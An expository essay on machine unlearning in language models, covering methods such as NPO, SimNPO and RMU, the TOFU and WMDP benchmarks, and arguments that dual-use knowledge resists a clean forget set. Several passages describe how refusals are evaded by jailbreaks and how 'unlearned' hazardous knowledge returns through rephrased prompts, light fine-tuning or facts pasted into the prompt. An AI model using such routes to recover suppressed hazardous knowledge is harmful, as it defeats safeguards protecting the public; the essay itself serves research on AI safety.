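# Dual-use knowledge and the cost of machine unlearning

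## What unlearning is and how it is done

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or expresses chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. The models are now mostly large language models, which learn to predict the next word in vast quantities of text. In the process, they store information their developers never wanted them to, such as private addresses, pages of copyrighted novels, and details of work with dangerous viruses. An unlearning method tries to remove some of this information and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

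The idea of unlearning grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Many machine-learning researchers think this right also covers models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that lawyers still dispute this. Deleting one person's row from a database is quick, but on this reading the company must also deal with a model trained on the records of thousands of people or more. Scrapping the whole model seems excessive, and training a new one without that person's records is very expensive and would have to be repeated for later requests. Researchers therefore looked for a cheaper method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, date the proposal to a 2015 paper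 by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Most of the early work dealt with classifiers, which choose from a short fixed list of answers.

Once models could write free text, people wanted unlearning to do more than delete records. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a defence against people who would use a model to help build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Developers mostly guard against this by training models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. If the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, a jailbreak can't extract it. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark paper, adds that such knowledge often enters through web-scale training or third-party fine-tuning, where the developer has little control over the data, so it can only be dealt with afterwards.

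In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data. A dangerous capability, by contrast, doesn't correspond to a specific set of data. Even after a model has unlearned a particular chemical synthesis, they argue, it may rebuild the capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept.

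### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals of unlearning. Removal aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppression aims to make chosen content less likely to appear in the model's outputs, regardless of what information remains in the parameters.

Removal is hard because nobody can look up the parameters that store a given training example and blank them out. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model on the remainder. The field calls this the "gold standard" because data that never entered training cannot have affected the result. Other procedures offer the same guarantee with less computation by organising training so that the developer has to repeat only part of it after a deletion request. But the developer must have planned for this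 before the first run, so these procedures cannot be used on existing models such as Llama 3 405B.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard its formal statement. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget and $R = D \setminus F$ the rest. Training involves chance (two runs on the same data produce different parameters), so the comparison has to be between distributions of models and not between single models. Write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ for the distribution of the unlearned model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for that of a model trained on $R$ alone. Exact unlearning requires

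$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

and approximate unlearning requires only that some chosen distance between the two stay within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

The distance may compare parameters or behaviour. In either case the yardstick is the retain-only model, the one that never saw the forgotten data.

Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they describe retraining, and this caution is justified for hazardous knowledge because retraining excludes only what a developer can identify in the training data. It offers no guarantee about latent information, which a model can produce by combining patterns in its training data even though no single example states it. A developer can leave out a scientific paper on designing novel viruses, but a model may assemble instructions for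 synthesising a toxic molecule from many ordinary chemistry texts. Even a phone number can reappear after every document containing it has been removed, because the model can still generate numbers in the same format.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removal as they define it. Most work on hazardous knowledge would then need another name, because it aims to control what the model does rather than to delete a dataset. Even so, the broader usage is now established. The main methods for language models, described below, all aim at suppression or something close to it, and none guarantees that the result will match a model trained only on the retained data.

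### Two sets and one objective

Nearly every unlearning method starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds examples that represent what the model should forget, and the retain set holds examples that represent what it should keep. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, lists four things a developer wants from a method. The model's answers to prompts from the forget set should differ greatly from its original ones, and so should its answers to paraphrases of those prompts that weren't used during unlearning. Its answers on the retain set should stay much the same, and the whole procedure should take less compute than retraining.

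The usual way to pursue this is to minimise a sum of two losses, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, while $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget examples. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the standard training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the model's probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting more and preserving performance on the retain examples.

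The retain term only measures damage to the model's performance on the retain examples. If a method destroys the model's knowledge of vaccine design and no retain example involves vaccine design, the term does not change. This hardly matters in the formal definition, where the retain set is all the remaining training data, but in practice the retain set is a sample, often a small one. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, observe that the model should keep every fact outside the target, a far larger collection that nobody has written down, and that the retain set therefore defines the effective forget set. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, criticize most evaluations for assuming that somebody already knows which examples belong in the forget set.

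### From gradient ascent to SimNPO

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters, step by step, to lower the prediction loss. Gradient ascent runs the same process backwards on the forget set. Its forget loss is the training loss with the sign flipped,

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

so minimising it drives down the probability of every forget response. With a retain term added, the method goes by the name of gradient difference.

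The flaw is that the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the procedure can always improve its score by pushing further. Zhang and colleagues analysed this in a simple classifier. For an example that the classifier has already forgotten completely, the gradient stays about as large as the input itself, so every further step moves the model as far as the last. When they ran plain gradient ascent on a language model, its usefulness on other tasks quickly fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can avoid it, but the right moment to stop varies from case to case, and they found no pattern in it.

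Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from a technique for teaching models which answers people prefer. That technique, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs, a better answer and a worse one. NPO treats each forget response as the worse answer and does without the better one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

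where $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The added 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor at zero. Its effect is clearest in the gradient, which equals that of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by a weight:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta + \pi_{ref}(y|x)^\beta}.$$

For example, with $\beta = 1$, the weight is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and the update is plain gradient ascent. The weight falls to about 0.18 once the response is ten times less likely than it was at the start, and to about 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. In a logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof does not cover language models,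 where the evidence for NPO is experimental.

In one of those experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the weight of the retain term, from 0 to 2, and both forgetting and usefulness improved. Forgetting got worse only at higher weights, so raising $\lambda$ does not always trade forgetting for usefulness. They guess that the retain term preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, and that together they bring the model closer to one that never learned those facts.

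Fan and colleagues found fault with the comparison to $\pi_{ref}$. Because the weight starts near 1 for every example, NPO behaves like gradient ascent in the early rounds, just when a large drop in usefulness can happen. It also shares out its effort badly. Examples that the original model had memorised strongly need the most work, and NPO tends to under-forget them while it goes on pushing easy ones that are already far enough gone. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and corrects for the length of the response, $|y|$, instead. With its optional margin parameter at the default of zero, the loss becomes

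$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right].$$

The quantity $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ is the model's average probability per token (roughly, per word), so how strongly training pushes the model to unlearn an example now depends on how confidently the model still produces it, rather than on how far the model has moved from its starting point. Short responses, which NPO handled worst, get more weight early in training.

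### Representation misdirection

The method that Li and colleagues built for hazardous knowledge works inside the model instead of on its output probabilities. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks one layer fairly early in the stack and spoils its activations on hazardous text:

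$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\|M_{updated}(t) - c\cdot u\big\|_2^2\right].$$

$M_{updated}(t)$ is the layer's activation for token $t$ in the model under change, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text. The vector $u$ has length one and points in a direction drawn at random once and then held fixed, while the constant $c$ stretches it. Minimising the loss drags the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same large and meaningless vector, and the later layers can do little with it. A second term holds benign text in place by penalising any departure from $M_{frozen}$, the untouched original:

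$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\big\|M_{updated}(t) - M_{frozen}(t)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{forget} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}$, where $\alpha$ weights the retain loss, as $\lambda$ did above. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and lets the method run on larger models. It unlearns two subjects at once by alternating between them, with one update on biology and then one on cybersecurity.

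Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from papers on PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and the cybersecurity forget set from a crawl of GitHub, a code-hosting site. For the retain set, they used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also prepared collections of ordinary biology and computing text, but left them out because RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text. Training on closely related retain text tended to restore the knowledge that the forget term was removing. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish everyday virology from the enhancement of a pathogen, and the model gets worse at the subjects nearest the target.

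Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as obfuscation because it scrambles how the model handles a subject without any comparison to a retain-only model. Li and colleagues had already conceded that a method that changes three layers perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it.

### Forget quality and utility

Researchers judge unlearning by two scores. Forget quality measures how thoroughly the target knowledge has been removed, and utility measures how well the model still does everything else it should. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question scores well on forget quality, in a sense, but has no utility.

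The most careful measure of forget quality comes from TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Because the authors are invented, no model's earlier training can have included them. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and separately train a retain-only model without those authors. For each forget question, they compute both models' truth ratios, the probability of the correct answer relative to wrong alternatives. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a difference between the two models' sets of ratios. A value near zero is strong evidence that the models differ, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

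Fan and colleagues tested the methods above on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B-chat. The last column gives ROUGE-L, which measures overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, for the authors whose information the model should have retained.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retain-only model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
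| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Gradient ascent destroys the model's ability to write coherent text and still scores almost nothing on forgetting, because a model never trained on the forgotten authors would still write coherently. SimNPO beats NPO in every column, though both easily clear the 0.05 threshold and their utility differs by only 0.01. Overall utility under NPO falls only from 0.62 to 0.57, but the last column shows that overlap with the correct answers about the retained authors, the questions most like the forgotten ones, falls by half. The average falls much less because scores on real authors and world facts barely change.

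Few other evaluations test forgetting as strictly. Yoon and colleagues report that most only count how often a model fails to give the reference answer, without comparing it to a retain-only model, and that even some later studies using TOFU omit this comparison. A model that refuses every question would pass such a test. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported results depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and whether they try to recover the unlearned knowledge.

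### How the WMDP questions came about

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released alongside RMU. It consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker would proceed. The biology threat model covers choosing, designing, building and testing an agent. The cybersecurity one runs from reconnaissance of the target to what an intruder does once inside, and the chemistry one covers procurement, synthesis, purification, transport and use. The writers then wrote questions that an attacker might face during these steps.

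WMDP's questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Some questions cover a precursor, such as research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which stands in for the creation of new ones. Others sit near the boundary of a sensitive topic or concern one component of a weapon, such as the part of a piece of malware that triggers it. Li and colleagues describe three tiers of knowledge: general science, which a model should keep; expert-level material, which WMDP tests; and recipes for weapons, which it leaves out. They favoured questions about offensive over defensive knowledge, because a model without knowledge of biosafety protocols is less useful to the people who need them.

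At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Specialists removed any questions they thought were sensitive, and two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls.

A method that does well on WMDP targets the top tier by removing the middle one, so it also removes material that working scientists use. The question writers included the engineering of viral vectors, for instance, while acknowledging its significant benefits for gene therapy. Li and colleagues seem to have considered this tradeoff. They used the chemistry questions only to measure hazard and did not try to unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the gain would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

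The forget score on WMDP is accuracy, which should fall towards 25%, the rate of blind guessing. Li and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on MMLU from 58.1% to 57.1%. These tests don't compare the unlearned model with a retain-only model. A low score could equally mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it still has it but can't produce it. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did only slightly better than chance, and an automated jailbreak run on two prompts failed. Later studies, collected by Yoon and colleagues, found that rephrased prompts or a little further training often bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge, so knowledge described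 as "forgotten" in this literature has often only been suppressed.

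## Why an output's appropriateness depends on its use

Even if an unlearning method removed knowledge perfectly and permanently, the developer would still have to decide which answers the model should stop giving. In much of biology, chemistry and computing, the developer can't decide this from the answer alone. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about security flaws, which cybersecurity professionals rely on but others could use to cause harm.

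An answer like this is a dual-use output, meaning that it can serve a beneficial or harmful purpose depending on who uses it and how. Researchers also apply the term to other things. Bogen and colleagues mostly apply it to whole AI systems. *ConceptGuard* applies it to concepts, and files a request for help bypassing a firewall under "computer networks" because people also ask harmless questions about network security. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, applies it to prompts that leave the user's intent unclear. In each case, the text doesn't specify the purpose, so someone has to guess it.

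### From the model to the use

Bogen and colleagues argue that a model is not equivalent to its outputs, and that its outputs are not equivalent to the uses people make of them. Unlearning acts only on the model, so it can't by itself settle whether a use is harmful.

A model's output depends on the prompt as well as the parameters, so removing information from the parameters doesn't guarantee that it won't appear in an output. Suppose a company retrains its model without one person's records. A user then types in that person's address and a few demographic details, and the model infers a private fact about the person's health from what it learned from the records of many similar people. This can happen even when the retraining is exact. Hazardous knowledge can return the same way when a user pastes the unlearned material into the prompt and asks the model to reason about it. Bogen and colleagues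 point out that multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't test this kind of open-ended reasoning, so a good score on them isn't evidence that the model can't do it.

They illustrate the gap between outputs and uses with a comparison from criminal justice. Some courts use models that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The model, the scores it gives to a population, and a magistrate's use of a score when deciding on bail are three separate things, so correcting the model does not change how the magistrate uses its scores.

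Unlearning doesn't always act on the model itself, since Bogen and colleagues note that many people now count output filters as unlearning, and a filter blocks a model's outputs without changing the model. But filters have the same limitation. They can't control what a user does with an answer after receiving it, and no developer can foresee every use.

Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can make some unsafe outputs less likely, and a person who never gets an answer can't misuse it. But they argue that unlearning withholds an answer from everybody or from nobody, whatever each person wanted it for. They also think this difficulty is much older than language models. The computer scientist Ed Felten calls the hope of building a machine that can do everything except one forbidden thing the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Bogen and colleagues' example of a machine that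 can't design a bioweapon is a toaster, which can do little besides make toast.

Refusals and filters can't depend on what happens after an answer either, so this argument is no reason to prefer them across the board. But unlearning differs in its timing. The developer makes the choice before anybody has asked anything, whereas a refusal or a filter can at least depend on the prompt, and a restriction on access can depend on who is asking.

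### Three cases from chemistry

Bogen and colleagues test the argument by imagining a model that has unlearned "how to synthesize a toxic molecule". They ask what this unlearning would achieve, leaving aside whether anyone could turn that phrase into a training target.

In one version, the user already has a recipe from somewhere else but can't follow parts of it, and the model explains them. The user can make the molecule only by combining the recipe with the model's explanations, so removing the recipe from the model would change nothing. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the model's ability to explain laboratory chemistry, which chemistry students need.

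In another version, the user knows everything except one detail, such as how a single reaction behaves. The detail is harmful only when combined with what this user already knows, so a reviewer who read the whole conversation would find nothing wrong. This seems the harder of the two versions for any safeguard to handle, because a user who asks about a recipe has to reveal some of it, while a user who needs one missing detail can ask a question that thousands of students also ask.

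Bogen and colleagues mention but set aside the objection that the user might have found the same detail with a search engine. I think this objection deserves more weight. If the detail is in any textbook, the model has contributed very little to the harm, and the example shows only that a model's answer can be part of a harmful project. But the objection doesn't support unlearning, because removing a detail that anyone can look up would delay the malicious user by a few minutes and make the model worse for everyone else.

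The remaining case is a model that suggests formulas for new drugs. Arguably, one purpose of such a model is to let people with less expertise take part in drug discovery. A US executive order, since rescinded, warned of nearly the same effect in models that lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. The drug model also can't establish that a molecule is safe for people to take, which requires laboratory experiments and drug trials after the model has produced its output.

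A developer who knew everything about the user could judge the answer in the recipe and missing-piece cases, but not in the drug case, because nobody yet knows what the molecule does. The drug case is good evidence that safety isn't a property of the model alone. It is weaker evidence about misuse, since an honest company will run the trials before it gives the drug to patients.

### When the same answer changes sign

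A small calculation shows how much depends on the users. Let $y$ be an answer and $c$ a context, meaning a kind of user with a kind of purpose. Let $p(c)$ be the share of requests that come from that context, and $v(y,c)$ the good or harm that the answer does there. The expected value of giving the answer is

$$V(y) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,v(y,c).$$

Suppose that there are only two contexts. A legitimate use brings a benefit of 1, and a misuse does harm of 500. If 0.1% of requests come from people who will misuse the answer, then

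$$V(y) = 0.999 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 500 = +0.499,$$

and the model should answer. If the rate is 1%, then

$$V(y) = 0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 500 = -4.01,$$

and it should not. The answer is the same, word for word, and only the population of users has changed. With benefit $b$ and harm $h$, the sign flips at a misuse rate of $b/(b+h)$, which is 1 in 501 here, or about 0.2%.

These numbers are only illustrative. A real developer would struggle to tell a misuse rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, even though the decision depends on the difference. The decision also affects the rate, because people with harmful aims will move to whichever model answers them. And the formula values each answer separately, so it doesn't account for users who combine several harmless answers.

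Withholding the answer from everyone has a value of zero. In the population with 1% misuse, answering everyone has a value of −4.01, so unlearning would be an improvement. But a system that could answer only the legitimate users would have a value of +0.99, which is the benefit those users lose because the model treats everyone alike.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cybersecurity requests, offers some evidence on how models react when users say who they are or why they are asking. It added a sentence of context to each of 50 tasks, saying that the user was doing a lab assignment, worked on a security team, was carrying out a penetration test (an attack on a client's own systems, with the client's permission), or wanted to benchmark the model. Of the five models tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model changed their behaviour very little. I'm not sure this shows a failure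 to understand context, since anyone can claim to work on a security team, and a model that relied on such claims would give its answers to anyone willing to lie.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by considering only the worst person who might read the answer. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking questions, the dual-use rubric gives a response 0 if a harmful actor would be measurably closer to their goal after reading it. A response passes if it stays at a conceptual or defensive level, so that a motivated bad actor would still have to supply the key steps. The rubric counts only $v(y,c)$ in the harmful context and leaves out $p(c)$ and the benefit to everyone else. This makes it practical, since a grader needs no information about the population, but the answer worth +0.499 above would fail. The rubric is also hard to apply because a grader can't tell how close the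 reader already was to the goal.

### Content that is harmful in nearly every context

The best reply to this argument is that some content has almost no good uses, so a developer doesn't need to know who is asking for it. Bogen and colleagues concede that such content exists. They say a developer may be able to remove data such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, or intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent, from a training set. *ConceptGuard*'s instructions for labelling prompts similarly leave out any concept where merely seeking information can be sensitive or risky.

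The two examples differ, however. Bogen and colleagues class the intimate images as intrinsically harmful. Producing or showing such an image already wrongs the person in it, so $v(y,c)$ is negative almost whatever the viewer intends. They mention an exception in a footnote. Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images to a separate tool so that it could recognise copies on its platform and take them down. This exception concerns detecting images and gives no reason for a public model to generate them.

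The smallpox data belongs to a different class, data with a high potential for harmful use. Bogen and colleagues note that a formula isn't enough to produce a molecule, so the harm still depends on somebody's skill and equipment, but the potential harm is much larger. If the harm in the calculation above were 10 million instead of 500, a misuse rate of about one in 10 million would be enough for the expected harm of answering to outweigh the benefit. No developer could promise a rate that low among public users. The use still matters in principle, but the decision is the same for any realistic population.

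So the objection succeeds for a certain class of content, which is a reasonable target for unlearning. I wouldn't extend it much further, because most of what worries people is latent information, which a model can put together from ordinary texts with important legitimate uses. Nobody proposes to remove high school chemistry to prevent that. Where to draw the line in the training data is a separate problem. Even for illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse, Bogen and colleagues say that removing the data may be necessary but isn't sufficient.

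### Why risk thresholds mention the user's skill

AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, the thresholds in these frameworks describe a model together with a user. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the ability to make a weapon depends on both.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has two such thresholds. A model crosses the one for known kinds of weapon if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The one for novel weapons covers those that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and it assumes a much more capable user, a team with millions of dollars and support from people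 with recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses this threshold if it lets the team do, from design to deployment, what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The reason for specifying the user becomes clearer if one splits up the harm in the earlier calculation. For a malicious user with skill $s$, the harm that an answer $y$ adds is roughly

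$$h = \big[P(\text{success} \mid s, y) - P(\text{success} \mid s, \text{baseline})\big] \times D,$$

where $D$ is the damage if the attempt succeeds and the baseline is what the user could have done without the model. An expert who can already build the weapon gains almost nothing from the answer, so the bracket is close to zero. It is also close to zero for a novice who reads the answer and still can't act on it. The same answer can therefore be harmless to give to either of them and dangerous to give to somebody in between.

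Novices also matter because there are so many of them. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said that helping people with basic technical training could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

The search-engine reply concerns the baseline, because an output makes less difference if the user could have got the same help elsewhere. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date presumably prevents each new model from looking harmless just because its predecessor already gave most of the help.

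In August 2026, OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, and treated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. This wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported that same month, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

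For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. A commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If $D$ is 50,000, the harm of 500 used above corresponds to a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of success. If the model enables an extra 0.01% of malicious novices, $h$ is only 5, and the answer does more good than harm until about one user in six is malicious. If it enables all of them, $h$ is 50,000, and the limit falls to about one malicious user in 50,000. The complaint is serious because a threshold that covers both cases gives a developer a lot of room to decide what it means.

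In cybersecurity, the user's skill has begun to matter less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists lower barriers to entry for malicious actors as one source of risk, alongside attacks that do more damage. But the Preparedness Framework's High threshold for cybersecurity concerns what the model can automate and doesn't mention novices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the next level up, "Critical". This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

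This weakens one part of Bogen and colleagues' argument. In all their examples, a person reads an answer and then has to do something difficult with it, but an agent that breaks into a computer has already done the difficult part. The person's purpose still matters. A penetration tester and a thief could use the same agent to break into the same server, and the difference would be whether the owner had agreed.

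## Why dual-use knowledge has no clear forget set

Unlearning methods can't act directly on a developer's decision about which answers a model should stop giving. They work from a forget set, and somebody has to choose the examples that go into it. Li and colleagues were worried that a model might help somebody build a weapon. They chose biology papers for the forget set and then checked whether the model could still answer the WMDP questions. But a model can lose its knowledge of the papers, its ability to answer the questions, or its ability to help build a weapon, and keep the other two.

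### Documents, knowledge and capabilities

In a privacy request, the developer can list the records to remove, so the forget set is the target itself. In other cases, the developer wants the model to lose the facts in the documents, including any it also learned elsewhere. With hazardous subjects, the documents usually stand for a capability, such as planning a chemical synthesis.

Barez and colleagues describe a piece of knowledge as fairly localised, like a single fact or pattern. A capability combines many pieces, sometimes from different fields, so a harmful capability can arise from pieces that are each harmless. They also warn that a model made to unlearn one chemical synthesis might still work out how to make a harmful substance from other starting materials.

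Unlearning cases can be ordered by how easily the knowledge can be traced back to training examples. Removing the effect of specific examples is relatively straightforward. General knowledge that many examples share is harder to remove, though still traceable. Next comes knowledge whose safety depends on the context. The hardest cases are abilities such as sophisticated problem-solving, which no particular examples teach because it arises from combining basic language understanding with reasoning skills.

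Context-dependent knowledge seems out of place in this ordering. Whether a fact about a software flaw is safe to share depends on who wants it, but that doesn't make the fact harder to find in the training data. A developer may know exactly which documents contain it and still not know whether to remove them. Capabilities pose a different problem, because the developer may have no idea which documents produced one, even when certain that it should be removed.

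Even deleting specific examples takes some judgement. Bogen and colleagues imagine a person who asks a company to remove pictures of them from an image model's training data. The company could delete only the photos that show this person alone, or it could also delete family photos, which show other people who made no request, or photos where the person is in the background. The tools for finding all these pictures in a huge dataset are also imperfect.

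When the target is a capability, Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several attempts at defining it. They compare this to designing rewards for reinforcement learning, where an agent finds an unexpected way to score well and the designer must rewrite the reward. A developer would similarly discover new ways for a harmful capability to show up and adjust the forget set each time. This seems realistic, but it means the first forget set is a guess and somebody has to notice each failure before it does damage.

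### Two documents and six facts

Removing a document from the training data can have a different effect from removing the knowledge it contains. For example, suppose document A states facts 1 to 4, document B states facts 3 to 5, and a model has learned both. If the developer deletes A and retrains, the model loses facts 1 and 2 but retains 3 and 4, because B also states them. If the developer instead removes the knowledge in A, the model loses all four facts, including two of the three in B, even though nobody objected to B.

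The right result depends on why someone wanted A removed. US copyright law protects a document's wording but not the facts in it, so A's publisher has no copyright complaint if the model still knows fact 3. But if the aim was to remove fact 3 because it is a step in making a nerve agent, deleting A fails if the model still knows that fact.

The dangerous fact could be a sixth one that neither document states but that follows from facts 4 and 5. Such a fact is latent information.

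| What the developer removes | Facts the model still holds | Can it work out fact 6? | Can it do so if the user supplies fact 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Document A | 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| All of A's knowledge | 5 | No | Yes |
| Facts 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 3 | No | No |

In general, let $K$ be the facts that the training data states, $S$ the facts that the developer removes, $P$ the facts that a user puts in the prompt, and $T$ the dangerous target. Write $\mathrm{Cl}(X)$ for everything the model can work out from a set of facts $X$, including $X$ itself. Unlearning protects against this user only if

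$$T \cap \mathrm{Cl}\big((K \setminus S) \cup P\big) = \varnothing,$$

and its price is $S \setminus T$, the harmless facts that the developer had to remove along the way. When the target is fact 6, every fact that the developer removes is harmless, since no document states fact 6. A user who knows more also forces a larger $S$. If the user can supply both 4 and 5, no choice of $S$ is enough, and the developer would have to weaken the model's ability to draw conclusions.

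### Too narrow and too wide

Bogen and colleagues point out that one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum. A forget set made of papers about toxic molecules is too narrow because it leaves out the curriculum. Including the curriculum would block the derivation, but the model could then no longer help with chemistry homework. Bogen and colleagues also argue that whole topics, such as synthetic biology, are too broad and vague for a developer to work out which training examples to keep, although some proponents of unlearning write as if developers could target them.

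Their other main example is Spiderman. Suppose a company wants an image model to stop drawing him, so it removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it can find and retrains. The new model may still produce something very similar by generalising from the remaining pictures. The company could also remove everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but it would remove far more than the company intended. It also isn't obvious whether photos of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes belong in the forget set.

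Copyright law doesn't provide a clear boundary either. An image infringes copyright if its expression is "substantially similar" to the original, and courts have no formula for deciding this. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer might have to make a model unlearn other, non-infringing cartoon mice to keep it from drawing one that looks too much like Mickey Mouse.

They also cite an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn information about biohazards, then restored its ability to answer questions about them by training it on unrelated, benign text. They take this as a sign that nobody can say which training data contribute to an unsafe capability. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unlearning may only have suppressed the knowledge, in which case the benign text needn't have contributed to the capability.

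A user can also restore knowledge through the prompt, as the user above does by supplying fact 4. Bogen and colleagues call this "ununlearning", a term they take from Shumailov and colleagues, and warn that the model might even give the same answer as if no unlearning had taken place.

A user can supply the facts a model is missing by pasting in the right paper, but only if they know which paper is relevant, and a novice often won't. That ignorance offers less protection when the model has a search tool, because the model can look up the missing facts without the user knowing what they are.

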